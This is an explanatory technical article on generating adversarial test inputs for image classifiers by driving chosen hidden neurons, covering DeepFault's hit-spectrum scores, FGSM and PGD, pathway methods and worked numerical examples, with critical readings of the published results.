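# Generating adversarial test inputs by driving chosen neurons while staying close to the original

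## What is generated, and the concepts needed

Neuron-driven test generation finds inputs on which a neural network errs. A tester starts from an input that a trained network classifies correctly, picks one or more of the network's internal units, or neurons, and alters the input slightly so that those neurons respond more strongly. If the network's answer is now wrong, the tester has found a failure close to an input that seemed safe. The approach grew out of software testing, where engineers have long examined a program's internals as well as its results.

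Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019), in *DeepFault*, ran the procedure on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The images came from MNIST, a public set of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 by 28 grey pixels with a label from 0 to 9. The network had 150 internal neurons in five layers of 30 and classified 96.6% of the test images correctly. Eniser and colleagues took 100 images that it classified correctly, ten for each digit, and changed the pixels of each to raise a single neuron's output, moving no pixel by more than a tenth of the range from black to white. The network classified 16% of the changed images correctly.

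In this example, the correctly classified image is the seed input, and the difference between the new image and its seed is the perturbation. The target neuron is the one whose activation the tester tries to raise. The cap is the largest change allowed to any single pixel, here 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The failure rate is the share of generated inputs that the network misclassifies, here 84%.

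### Neurons, activations and gradients

A neuron takes the numbers coming out of the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function φ:

a = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result, a, is the neuron's activation for that input. The first layer holds the pixels, and the last holds one score per class. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. The layers in between are the hidden layers. Training adjusts the weights until the network's answers fit the labels of the training data.

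A common choice of φ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The networks in *DeepFault* use a variant, leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by 0.01 instead. When an ordinary ReLU neuron's sum is well below zero, a small change to a pixel leaves its output at zero, so there is no way to tell which changes to the image would help activate it. With leaky ReLU, the output still changes slightly, and this small slope shows which way to change the image.

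That slope is the gradient with respect to the input, which has one number per pixel, giving the rate at which the activation rises as that pixel gets brighter. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, an early and influential system for testing networks from the inside, point out that training already uses nearly the same computation. Training treats the weights as variables and holds the input fixed, while test generation does the reverse. The same computation gives the gradient of anything the network computes, including a hidden neuron's activation, a class score or the loss, which is a number that grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct label. The main choice in generating these tests is whether to follow the gradient of the loss or that of a hidden neuron.

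*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why changing each pixel by a tenth can have a large effect. If every input component moves by ε in the direction its weight favours, the weighted sum grows by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of components. The sum can therefore grow a lot when n is large, even though the cap ε stays fixed. With 784 pixels, a made-up but plausible average weight of 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the sum rises by about 3.9. The rise will be smaller in practice, since a pixel that is already black cannot go darker. The paper makes this argument for linear models and supposes that deep networks behave linearly enough to have the same problem, but for a neuron in the first hidden layer the sum has exactly this form. So raising a neuron under a tight cap is fairly easy, though it may not cause the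 network to make an error.

### Adversarial inputs and the label assumption

The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest perturbation r that makes a classifier f assign a chosen wrong label l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

Here ‖r‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the perturbation. An exact solution is hard to compute, so the experiments used an approximate one. The direction of the perturbation matters far more than its size. On one MNIST network with two hidden layers, perturbations averaging about 0.06 per pixel (root mean square) brought accuracy down to 0%, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits hardly readable, only reduced it to 51%.

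The definition has barely changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes a natural-looking input, made by a small and well-crafted change to a real one, that makes the model give the wrong output. Judging an output wrong requires a correct label, and nobody has labelled the new input. Pei and colleagues therefore run several networks built for the same task on the new input and treat a disagreement as a sign that one of them is probably wrong. *DeepFault* and the direct attacks described below test one network at a time and rely on the assumption that the new input keeps the label of its seed because the two are close. An adversarial input is therefore a slightly changed input that the network misclassifies, where the correct label is assumed to be unchanged. Goodfellow and colleagues described the same shortcut, in the related setting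 of training on such inputs, as "a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points".

Assuming that an altered image keeps its original label is sensible for small changes, and it spares the tester from labelling thousands of images by hand. On simple images, the assumption must fail once the cap exceeds 0.5, if not earlier. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, observe that such a cap permits turning any image into a uniform grey rectangle, which no classifier could label correctly. They were disputing an earlier paper that had reported 70% accuracy at a cap of 0.7. Goodfellow and colleagues defended their own MNIST cap of 0.25 by arguing that each pixel there encodes little more than "ink" or "no ink", and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. An altered 3 may stop being a 3 before it turns uniformly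 grey. If so, a network that no longer classifies it as a 3 is correct, and the tester has counted a failure that never happened. Later work tested the assumption with human participants and measured how often it holds.

### Attacking the output directly

The obvious rival to driving hidden neurons is to go after the error itself. A direct attack changes the input so as to raise the loss, and the simplest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

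x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the seed, y its label, θ the network's weights, L the loss and ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the sign of each component of the gradient, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly ε, up or down. This cap is usually written ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, meaning that no component changes by more than ε. A second constraint keeps pixels within their valid range. To push the network towards a particular wrong label t, the method subtracts ε times the sign of the gradient of L(θ, x, t) instead. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) notes that the method needs only one backward pass through the network, which makes it suitable for producing adversarial inputs in bulk.

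The method is crude, but it works on undefended networks. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a network on MNIST at ε = 0.25, and it misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. They also tested CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels in colour, in ten classes such as dog, bird and car. The error rate was 87.15% at ε = 0.1, on rescaled pixel values. Mądry and colleagues found that an MNIST network's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4% at ε = 0.3. These figures are not comparable with the 84% from *DeepFault*, because the networks and the caps differ.

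FGSM assumes that the slope measured at the seed holds all the way out to the cap. Projected gradient descent (PGD) drops that assumption by taking many small steps and measuring the slope afresh at each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)))

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which moves any component more than ε from the seed back to that limit. The method is called "descent" because it descends on the negative of the loss. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 with a limit of 0.3, starting from a random point near the seed. PGD's advantage over FGSM is clearest on a hardened network. One they had trained on adversarial inputs kept 95.6% accuracy against FGSM, but 89.3% against PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts.

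They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients of the loss will do much better. The conjecture does not cover a method that follows the gradient of a hidden neuron, but it makes such a method unlikely to achieve a higher failure rate under the same cap. The more interesting possibility is that the method finds different failures.

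### Activation maximisation, and how the present task differs

Raising a chosen neuron by changing the input is an older idea than neuron-driven testing, and its first purpose was to understand networks. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, trace it to work by Erhan and colleagues in 2009. One starts from any image, often random noise, and repeats the step

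x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

where a is the activation of the chosen neuron and η a step size. The weights stay frozen. After enough steps (Zhu and Cangelosi use 1,000) the image shows what the neuron responds to most. Left to itself the procedure tends to produce fine-grained noise that excites the neuron strongly and means nothing to a person, so researchers add constraints that favour smooth, natural-looking pictures.

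The test generator has a different aim and less freedom. It must begin at a seed input and stay within the cap, because otherwise the borrowed label is worthless, and nobody minds if the result is uninformative to look at so long as the network gets it wrong. In symbols, the task is to

make aₙ(x′) large for the target neurons n, subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

and then to check whether the predicted class of x′ differs from that of x. The error appears nowhere in the first line. FGSM and PGD raise a quantity that is by definition high when the network is wrong, while a neuron-driven method raises something else and hopes that an error comes along with it. Zhu and Cangelosi also describe a halfway case, starting from a photograph and staying under a cap of 0.01 or 0.05 depending on the network. But the unit they raise there is the output score of a wrong class, which makes it a direct attack in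 all but name.

Szegedy and colleagues collected the MNIST images that most excited individual hidden units and found that each set shared a feature, such as a round stroke at the bottom or a straight diagonal one. When they did the same for random mixtures of units, the sets looked just as coherent, so they concluded that the information lies in the space of activations as a whole more than in single units. This complicates the case for singling out neurons. Some neurons may still be better targets than others, but anyone proposing a method on that basis has to demonstrate it.

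### Why testers look inside

The usual way to test a classifier is to collect labelled examples and count the mistakes. Labels are expensive, and a random sample rarely contains the odd combinations of features on which a network fails. Pei and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary network that tells faces from cars. A picture of a clown might activate both a neuron for noses and a neuron for the colour red, and be classified as a car, yet few test sets include a clown. Reading the code reveals almost nothing about how a network behaves, because the program is a short series of multiplications and the behaviour depends on weights that no programmer wrote.

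Testers of conventional programs typically measure code coverage, the share of the code that at least one test runs. This measure is useless for neural networks. In most of the systems that Pei and colleagues tried, one randomly picked input ran 100% of the code while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons. They therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold on at least one test input. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, gives 0.5 and 0.75 as typical thresholds. *RobOT* (2021) reports that most testing methods up to that year built on neuron coverage or a variant of it, and that several works also use FGSM and PGD to generate test cases. Coverage-based testing rests on the premise that inputs which reach more of the network will uncover more of its errors, but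 this premise has since drawn serious criticism.

Coverage treats all neurons alike. Fault localisation, also borrowed from software engineering, tries to find the parts responsible for failures. An engineer runs a suite of tests on a faulty program and records, for every statement, how many passing and how many failing tests executed it, and how many of each did not. Suppose 10 tests out of 100 fail. A statement that ran in 9 of the failures and only 5 of the 90 passes is a good place to start looking. A statement that ran in all 100 tests also ran in every failure, but that does not help locate the fault. A formula turns the four counts into a score for ranking the statements. Eniser and colleagues apply this method to neurons instead of statements, and drive the neurons with the highest scores. A statement either runs or does not, but every neuron computes something on every input, so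 the tester must first decide how large an activation has to be before the neuron counts as active.

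## Choosing which neurons to drive

Once a tester has set an activation threshold, they choose target neurons using a record of which neurons were active on which images and whether the network classified those images correctly. Eniser and colleagues tested their version of this method, DeepFault, on six networks, all very small by present standards.

| Network | Fully connected hidden layers | Trainable parameters | Test accuracy |
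|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST_1 | 5 layers of 30 neurons | 27,420 | 96.6% |
| MNIST_2 | 6 layers of 25 | 22,975 | 95.8% |
| MNIST_3 | 8 layers of 20 | 18,680 | 95.0% |
| CIFAR_1 | 4 layers of 128 | 411,434 | 70.1% |
| CIFAR_2 | 2 layers of 256 | 724,010 | 72.6% |
| CIFAR_3 | 1 layer of 512 | 1,250,858 | 76.1% |

DeepFault chose one to ten target neurons in the MNIST networks and ten to fifty in the CIFAR-10 networks. The CIFAR-10 networks also have convolutional layers, where each neuron responds to a small patch of the image.

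### Building the hit spectrum

The tester runs a labelled test set through the network one class at a time, because images of the same class tend to activate the same neurons. For every hidden neuron the tester keeps four counts:

- as: images on which the neuron was active and the network was right
- af: images on which the neuron was active and the network was wrong
- ns: images on which the neuron was inactive and the network was right
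- nf: images on which the neuron was inactive and the network was wrong

These four numbers are the neuron's hit spectrum, and they add up to the number of images. Eniser and colleagues leave out the input layer because a pixel cannot be at fault. They also leave out the output layer because its neurons only add up values from the previous layer. This second reason is weak, since the largest output determines the network's answer. A better reason to exclude the output layer is that raising the output neuron of a wrong class would be a direct attack.

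Failure counts can be small. With 10,000 test images in ten classes, MNIST_1 misclassifies about 34 images per class, and CIFAR_1 about 300. The seed inputs come from the same test set, so the scores draw on the images that the method later alters.

### Three suspiciousness scores

DeepFault borrows three formulas from software fault localisation:

Tarantula = [af / (af + nf)] / [af / (af + nf) + as / (as + ns)]

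Ochiai = af / √((af + nf) · (af + as))

D* = af³ / (as + nf)

Tarantula compares how often a neuron is active on failures with how often it is active on successes, and gives a score of 0.5 when the two rates are equal. Ochiai gives higher scores to neurons that are active on many of the failures and inactive on successes. D* has an adjustable exponent, commonly set to 3, that makes the score rise steeply with the number of failures on which the neuron was active.

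Suppose a network misclassifies 10 of 100 images. Neuron P is active on 8 of the failures and 18 of the successes. Neuron Q is active on only 2 images, both failures.

| Neuron | (as, af, ns, nf) | Tarantula | Ochiai | D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (18, 8, 72, 2) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 25.6 |
| Q | (0, 2, 90, 8) | 1.00 | 0.45 | 1.0 |

Tarantula ranks Q first, while Ochiai and D* rank P first. Tarantula gives the maximum score to any neuron that is never active on a correctly classified image, even if it was active on only one of the 34 failures, which is weak evidence.

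D* has a different weakness: as failures increase, it can start to rank an uninformative neuron above a useful one. Suppose a class has 1,000 images, and one neuron is active on 60% of the failures and 10% of the successes, which is a useful signal. Another is active on every image, so it carries no information. If the network gets 30 images wrong, D* gives the useful neuron 54 and the uninformative one 28. If it gets 300 wrong, the useful neuron scores about 30,700 and the uninformative one about 38,600. Tarantula and Ochiai rank the useful neuron first in both cases.

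There were roughly 30 failures per class on MNIST and 300 on CIFAR-10, and D* did badly on CIFAR-10. With ten target neurons on CIFAR_1, the failure rate was 80% when Tarantula chose them and 10% when D* did. The arithmetic may partly explain this, though nobody seems to have checked how many of the neurons D* chose were active on every input.

DeepFault selects the k neurons with the highest scores. If scores are tied, it first takes the neuron in the deeper layer, closer to the output, because Eniser and colleagues say deeper layers represent more meaningful features of the image.

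### Where the chosen neurons lie

On MNIST_3, with ten target neurons, all three formulas chose most of their neurons from the fourth to eighth hidden layers, and the other MNIST networks showed the same tendency. This is partly expected, because those five layers hold 100 of the network's 160 hidden neurons, so a neuron picked at random would probably come from them too. The rule for breaking ties also favors these layers.

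On CIFAR_3, D* put most of its fifty neurons in the early hidden layers, whereas Tarantula did not. Eniser and colleagues think this explains why D* did badly, since early layers turn pixels into simple features and deeper layers have more influence on the final decision. Their explanation is compatible with the arithmetic above. A neuron that responds to edges will be active on almost any photograph, so early layers are likely to contain neurons that are active on every input.

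They also conclude that an altered image is more likely to fool the network when the target neurons lie deep. But in their comparison the formula changes along with the layer, so either could be responsible. Rashedi and Schupp, in *Efficient Hit-Spectrum-Guided Fast Gradient Sign Method* (2025), better isolate the effect of depth by using the Ochiai formula throughout. They cut a network off after a chosen layer, score only the neurons in that layer, and drive the top five. They then measure the share of altered images that the full network assigns to one particular wrong class. On MobileNetV3, a compact image classifier with 2.5 million parameters, that share was 6.70% with a cut very near the input and 60.22% with a cut about a third of the way through the parameters. On SqueezeNet, another compact network, the figures were 6.25% and 22.90%.

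That looks like good evidence for going deep, but a later set of runs in the same paper makes it less clear. The text describes those runs as using about half of each network, yet they gave roughly 6 to 10% on both. One run on each network has exactly the same percentage and running time as the shallow cut, so the later runs may have used the shallow cuts instead.

### From single neurons to pathways

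A neuron can be active but have little effect on the network's output, because later layers may give it little weight. DeepFault's counts do not account for this. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee, 2024) introduces NP-SBFL, which adds a filter to account for it.

The filter is layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique for explaining a network's decisions. It starts from the score of the predicted class and passes that amount back through the network, layer by layer. Each neuron k divides its relevance Rₖ among the neurons in the layer before it, in proportion to what each contributed:

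Rⱼ = Σₖ (zⱼₖ / Σⱼ zⱼₖ) · Rₖ

Here zⱼₖ is the contribution of neuron j to neuron k, usually j's activation times the weight between them. If k has relevance 6 and two neurons contributed 2 and 1 to k, they receive relevance 4 and 2. All of a neuron's relevance is passed on, so every layer's relevance adds up to the same total.

For each image, Hashemifar and colleagues then find the smallest group of neurons in each layer that together hold more than 70% of the relevance, and call these neurons critical. An image adds to a neuron's hit spectrum only if the neuron was critical for that image. The suspicious pathway consists of the k highest-scoring neurons in each layer, from the first layer to the last.

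The method ranks each layer separately and does not trace a route from one chosen neuron to the next, so "pathway" is a loose term for what it selects. It also selects far more neurons than DeepFault does for the same k. On MNIST_3, with k = 10, it selects ten of the twenty neurons in each hidden layer, or half the hidden neurons in the network.

The filter also makes ns and nf zero for every neuron. These networks use ReLU and the threshold is zero, so an inactive neuron outputs exactly zero. It therefore contributes nothing to the next layer, gets no relevance and cannot be critical. With ns and nf at zero, Tarantula gives the same score, 0.5, to every neuron that was critical at least once on a success and once on a failure.

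Ochiai still works, but it now depends only on what share of the images that activated a neuron were failures. Barinel, the formula that Hashemifar and colleagues use in place of D*, measures the same share, so the two should choose the same neurons. Consistent with this, Ochiai and Barinel led to identical accuracy in eight of nine settings on MNIST with the simpler of the paper's two ways of altering images. If the experiments followed the printed algorithm, the Tarantula version, which produced the paper's best failure rate, chose its neurons largely by how the program happened to order ties.

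### When a neuron counts as active

All of these counts depend on the threshold. Eniser and colleagues call theirs predefined but do not give its value, so readers cannot reproduce their lists of target neurons from the paper alone. Hashemifar and colleagues use zero, as do Rashedi and Schupp. Zero is a natural choice with ReLU because it separates neurons with a positive output from those that output zero. Rashedi and Schupp add that a higher threshold may help when most neurons are active on most images.

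A single threshold for the whole network works badly for some neurons. Suppose a neuron's output lies between 2 and 4 on every image, near 4 on the failures and near 2 on the successes. With a threshold of 0 or 0.5, the neuron is always active, so its hit spectrum doesn't distinguish failures from successes. A threshold of 3 would separate them.

Guo, Tao and colleagues, in *White-Box Test Input Generation for Enhancing Deep Neural Network Models* (2025), therefore set a threshold for each neuron from its own outputs. Their method, SUNTest, goes through these steps:

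1. Run the training set through the network and record the neuron's output on every image.
2. Divide the range of outputs into 1,000 equal intervals and count the images in each.
3. Take the 100 intervals with the most images and average their midpoints. The result is the threshold.

A neuron is then active when its output exceeds its own usual level. The average gives all 100 intervals equal weight, so a ReLU neuron that outputs zero on most images still gets a threshold above zero.

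SUNTest differs from DeepFault in two other ways. It scores only the neurons in the second-to-last fully connected layer, and it builds the hit spectrum from training images, because the training set shaped the network's decisions. Using training images leaves the test images free to serve as seeds, but the method would fail on a network that classifies its whole training set correctly, since there would be no misclassifications to count.

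To compare thresholds, Guo and colleagues reversed the sign of the weights attached to the most suspicious neurons and counted the images the network then got wrong. They judged a choice of neurons better if it led to fewer errors. They tested eight networks on five test sets each. When they did this for the top 10% of neurons, SUNTest's thresholds gave the fewest errors in 36 of the 40 comparisons. On average, the error rate was 0.89 percentage points lower than with DeepFault's fixed threshold.

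They also tried using each neuron's average output as its threshold, an idea borrowed from an earlier tool called NNSlicer. This did slightly worse than the fixed threshold, with errors 1.13 points above SUNTest's. Whether tailoring the threshold to each neuron helps apparently depends on how it is done.

The same experiment suggests that no formula is best in general. With the top 10% of neurons reversed, Ochiai gave the lowest error rate in 21 of the 40 cases, Tarantula in 15 and D* in 4. With the top 20%, D* did best in 18, Ochiai in 14 and Tarantula in 8.

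### Steering errors towards a chosen class

DeepFault aims to make the network give any wrong answer. Rashedi and Schupp want to choose the wrong answer, for instance to have the network classify digits other than 0 as 0. They propose doing this through the hit spectrum alone, by making its counts depend on a target class t. They also compute the counts for a whole layer at once, which cut the time from 27 seconds to a quarter of a second on a network with ten layers of 100 neurons.

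Their algorithm goes through the images whose true class is t. For each neuron, af counts the images for which the neuron is active and the network fails to recognise the image as t. These are errors against t, although the paper claims that the resulting scores capture misclassifications "in favor of class t". If t is 0, for example, af can include zeros misclassified as sixes, but not sixes misclassified as zeros, which would be errors in favour of 0.

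Eniser and colleagues already built their spectra from one class at a time. They wanted to push images out of their correct class, so it made sense to count the images of that class that the network misclassified. Rashedi and Schupp make the same count but use it to alter images of all the other classes, where that reasoning does not apply. To match the claim, the algorithm would have to run over images of the other classes and count as failures only those that the network labels t. A 2021 DeepFault variant by Duran and colleagues, which Rashedi and Schupp cite, does separate errors by pairs of true and assigned class.

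The method might still work, for a different reason. A neuron that is inactive on every image of a 0 has af = 0 and gets an Ochiai score of zero. The ranking therefore favours neurons that are active on at least some images of a 0, and driving those could well make other digits look more like a 0. Something similar happened on a fully connected MNIST network, which classified 24.54% of the other digits as 0 after one step of alteration and 63.12% after ten. After ten steps the digits were hardly recognisable and had started to resemble 0s, so it is debatable whether classifying them as 0 was still a mistake.

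On LeNet, a small convolutional network, the same changes had the opposite effect. Going from one step to ten cut the share of digits read as 0 from 6.38% to 1.58%, and making each step five times larger cut it from 8.39% to 0%.

All the published results use class 0 as the target. If the network got every altered image wrong and spread its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, 11% would end up in class 0, so 60% is clearly more than an even spread would give. But a network may favour one class for distorted images whichever neurons one drives. Repeating the experiment with each of the ten classes as the target would settle this by showing whether the errors move with the target. The evidence so far does not establish that the class-specific spectrum influences which class the network predicts.

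### Does a high score mean a badly trained neuron?

Eniser and colleagues conclude that the weights of the neurons they call suspicious are "insufficiently trained". Their main evidence is that driving high-scoring neurons caused more errors than driving random ones on most of the networks. This is a good reason to use the scores to choose targets, but it does not show that the weights are insufficiently trained.

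Suppose a network sometimes misclassifies a 4 with a closed top as a 9. In the hit spectrum for the 4s, neurons that respond to a closed loop will be active on many of the failures and few of the successes, so they will score high. Driving them on an ordinary 4 will also push the network towards classifying it as a 9. Yet these neurons may be working correctly, since the network needs them to recognise real 9s. Eniser and colleagues would have observed the same results whether the neurons were faulty or responded to a feature that 4s and 9s sometimes share.

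One of their results fits the shared-feature reading fairly well. On the MNIST networks, altering images to raise only the top-ranked neuron also raised 78 to 90% of the top ten, depending on the formula. Neurons that rise together probably respond to something in common, and it is not obvious why separate failures of training would make them do so.

The analogy with software is also loose, despite the shared vocabulary. A program that fails a valid test has a bug, but Hashemifar and colleagues point out that a misclassification doesn't necessarily indicate a bug, because no trained network can be guaranteed to classify everything correctly. Some of the roughly 34 failures per class on MNIST_1 may be illegible digits, in which case there is no fault to locate.

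Testing whether particular neurons cause errors, rather than only correlate with them, requires changing those neurons and observing the effect. Guo and colleagues did this in their sign-reversal experiment, but the result is weak evidence for faulty neurons. Reversing the top 10% lowered the error rate by 2.90 percentage points on average. However, all their test sets contained adversarial images made by direct attacks, in proportions from 20% to 100%. On the fully adversarial sets, the original networks were already wrong on 97 to 100% of the images. When nearly all answers are wrong, almost any disturbance will correct a few. Guo and colleagues also did not compare their result with the effect of reversing randomly chosen neurons.

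The error rate on ordinary images can be estimated from the published results for two test sets, one 80% ordinary and 20% adversarial and the other entirely adversarial, by subtracting the adversarial share of the errors. For all eight original networks, this calculation matches the reported test accuracy to within 0.2 points. After the reversal, the estimated error rate on ordinary images rose on six of the eight networks, stayed the same on one and fell by about 0.6 points on the last. It rose from 1.4% to 3.3% on a LeNet trained on MNIST, and from 32.9% to 36.4% on a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 object classes.

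So on most of these networks, the suspicious neurons helped to classify ordinary images. Guo and colleagues accept that such neurons may also help to classify other inputs, and they use this to explain why errors rose sharply when they reversed more than a fifth of the layer. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the neurons are simply badly trained.

Other work on fault localisation starts by intervening on the network. *Mutation-based Fault Localization of Deep Neural Networks*, by Ghanbari, Thomas and colleagues, presents deepmufl, a tool that systematically modifies the network to find the parts responsible for a problem. It is meant to help developers correct a model's design, so it does not produce a list of neurons to drive.

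One could test the claim about training directly by retraining only the weights of the suspicious neurons, doing the same for an equal number of random neurons in the same layers, and comparing the errors on new images. Eniser and colleagues left repairing suspicious neurons to future work.

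## Changing an input by gradient ascent

After choosing the target neurons, the tester uses gradient ascent to change the seed input, moving each pixel in the direction that increases those neurons' activation. DeepFault uses the simplest version, a single step that does not depend on the network's prediction. Other methods take more steps or let the prediction influence the direction.

### DeepFault's single step

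Eniser and colleagues give their algorithm the target neurons, a set of correctly classified images, a step size and a cap. For each image it does the following:

1. Run the image through the network and compute, for every target neuron, the gradient of its activation with respect to the input.
2. For each pixel, take the mean of these gradients over the target neurons.
3. Multiply the mean by the step size, which is 1 for MNIST and 10 for CIFAR-10.
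4. If the result is larger than the cap in either direction, cut it back to the cap. The cap is 10% of the pixel range, so 0.1 on MNIST, where pixels run from 0 to 1, and 25.5 on CIFAR-10, where they run from 0 to 255.
5. Add the result to the pixel. If the new value falls outside the valid range, move it to the nearest valid value.

For a pixel u and k target neurons, this comes to

u′ = clip( u + cap( s · (1/k) · Σₙ ∂aₙ/∂u ) )

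where s is the step size, cap(·) limits the change and clip(·) keeps the pixel valid. Eniser and colleagues describe the scaling and the cap only in words, so their order here is the most natural reading of the text.

Before gradient ascent begins, the tester uses the labels to find images that the network classifies correctly and to decide which neurons to drive, since the hit spectra cover one class at a time. The ascent itself doesn't use the label, and the tester looks at the network's prediction only afterwards.

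FGSM also takes one step, but it moves nearly every pixel by the full cap. DeepFault scales each pixel's change with the size of its gradient component, so a pixel with little influence on the target neurons hardly moves. The difference shrinks when the step is large, because the cap then reduces many changes of different sizes to the same value. On MNIST, the largest change in an image averaged 0.1, exactly the cap, so the cap must have limited at least one pixel in almost every image, although Eniser and colleagues write that it rarely took effect.

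Generating one input took about 1 second on average for MNIST and 24.3 seconds for CIFAR-10, which is slow for a single step. This is partly because the algorithm computes a separate gradient for every target neuron, and the time on CIFAR-10 rose from about 3 seconds with ten target neurons to 48 seconds with fifty. The mean of these gradients equals the gradient of the mean activation, so a program could average the activations first and compute only one gradient.

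### A network with two pixels

A made-up network shows how the choice of targets affects the result. It has two pixels, a and b, and two hidden neurons:

h1 = ReLU(2a − b)

h2 = ReLU(2b − a)

The score for class A is h1, and the score for class B is 1.5 · h2. The seed (0.6, 0.5) gives h1 = 0.7 and h2 = 0.4, so the scores are 0.7 for A and 0.6 for B, and the network classifies the seed as A.

Suppose the tester drives h2, with a step size of 1 and a cap of 0.1. The gradient of h2 is −1 for pixel a and 2 for pixel b. Both exceed the cap in magnitude, so a goes down by 0.1 and b goes up by 0.1. The new input is (0.5, 0.6), and the network outputs B.

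| Neurons driven | New input | h1 (score of A) | h2 | Score of B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (seed) | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.60 | A |
| h2 | (0.5, 0.6) | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.05 | B |
| h1 | (0.7, 0.4) | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.15 | A |
| Both | (0.7, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.75 | A |

Driving both neurons raises both activations, as the tester intended, but the network still predicts class A. The gradient of h1 is 2 for a and −1 for b, so the mean gradient over the two neurons is 0.5 for each pixel, and both pixels get brighter by 0.1. Class B's score gets closer to class A's and would catch up if the cap were 0.2.

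A direct attack would follow the gradient of B's score minus A's, which is −3.5 for a and 4 for b. Under the same cap, it reaches (0.5, 0.6), the same input as driving h2 alone. Driving h1 as well undermines the attack because h1 supports the correct answer. Suspiciousness scores should exclude neurons like h1, but they only measure correlation and can't guarantee this.

### Conflicting gradients

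Driving h2 alone raised it by 0.3, but driving it together with h1 raised it by only 0.1, because the two neurons push each pixel in opposite directions and taking the mean partly cancels their effects.

Averaging the gradients can also lower a target neuron's activation. If the second neuron had a gradient of −4 for a and 1 for b, the mean of its gradient and h1's would be −1 for a and 0 for b. Pixel a would go down by 0.1, b would not change, and h1 would fall by 0.2. Eniser and colleagues recognised that this could happen, so they measured the share of target neurons whose activation rose.

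| Targets on MNIST | Share that rose | Targets on CIFAR-10 | Share that rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 10 | 91% |
| 2 | 99% | 20 | 92% |
| 3 | 97% | 30 | 90% |
| 5 | 97% | 40 | 89% |
| 10 | 91% | 50 | 88% |

These high rates confirm that the step raises the activations of the chosen neurons, but they measure only whether an activation rose, not by how much. Driving both neurons in the two-pixel network would score 100% even though the answer did not change.

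Conflict is also not the only way to fail. A single target has nothing to conflict with, yet the rate for one neuron on MNIST is 98%. The slope at the seed may not hold all the way to the new image, in which case one long step can overshoot. (The paper's appendix gives 100% for a single target under all three formulas, so the missing 2% may be a slip.)

The effect of adding targets is better evidence of conflict. When Eniser and colleagues drove randomly chosen neurons in MNIST_3, the network still classified 39% of the altered images correctly with one target and 87% with ten. Unrelated neurons have unrelated gradients, which largely cancel when averaged, so the image changes less. On CIFAR-10, the largest change to any pixel averaged about 15 grey levels with ten suspicious targets and 9 with fifty, which fits the same explanation.

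The rates also differ by formula. On CIFAR-10, the step raised 91 to 97% of the neurons that Tarantula or Ochiai had chosen, but only 65 to 81% of those that D* had chosen. D*'s neurons may have been harder to raise together, which could be another reason it did badly there. I would not rely heavily on the D* figures, however. Driving its top 40 neurons reportedly raised 65% of those 40, or 26 neurons, but only 17% of the top 50, or eight or nine. The top 50 includes the top 40, so these can't both be shares of neurons in one ranking.

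### Raising a pathway layer by layer

The pathways of Hashemifar and colleagues contain target neurons in every layer, which makes conflict more likely. Activating a neuron in a late layer may switch off one in an early layer, or the other way round, and an average gradient does nothing to prevent it. Their answer is multi-stage gradient ascent. It starts with the targets in the first layer, then moves on to the second while trying to keep the first active, and so on to the last. At layer L it changes the image so as to reduce

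loss = −a_L + Σ ( −a_l + |a_L − a_l| )

where a_L is the activation of a target in the current layer, a_l is the activation of a target in an earlier layer l, and the sum runs over all the earlier layers. The first term rewards a higher activation in the current layer, and the second does the same for the earlier ones. The third penalises any gap between them.

With one earlier layer, the formula simplifies to minus twice the smaller of the two activations. If the earlier target is at 0.7 and the current one at 0.4, the loss is −0.4 − 0.7 + 0.3 = −0.8. If a step raises the current target to 0.5 and lowers the earlier one to 0.6, the loss improves to −1.0. The earlier neuron can therefore weaken for a while, but once its activation drops below the current one's, this loss acts only to raise the earlier neuron.

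The formula makes less sense with more layers. If the target neuron in the fifth layer is already more active than all four before it, the loss is 3a₅ minus twice the sum of the other activations, so reducing the loss pushes a₅ down. The method then evens out the activations along the pathway instead of raising them all.

In each round, the algorithm takes one step per layer, then runs the network again and stops if the image is now misclassified. It therefore uses the correct label to decide when to stop, but not to choose the direction of a step. The step size is 5, and the distance limit is 0.006 on MNIST and 0.01 to 0.04 on CIFAR-10. The finished MNIST images differ from their seeds by far more than 0.006, so that limit presumably applies to each step and not to the total change.

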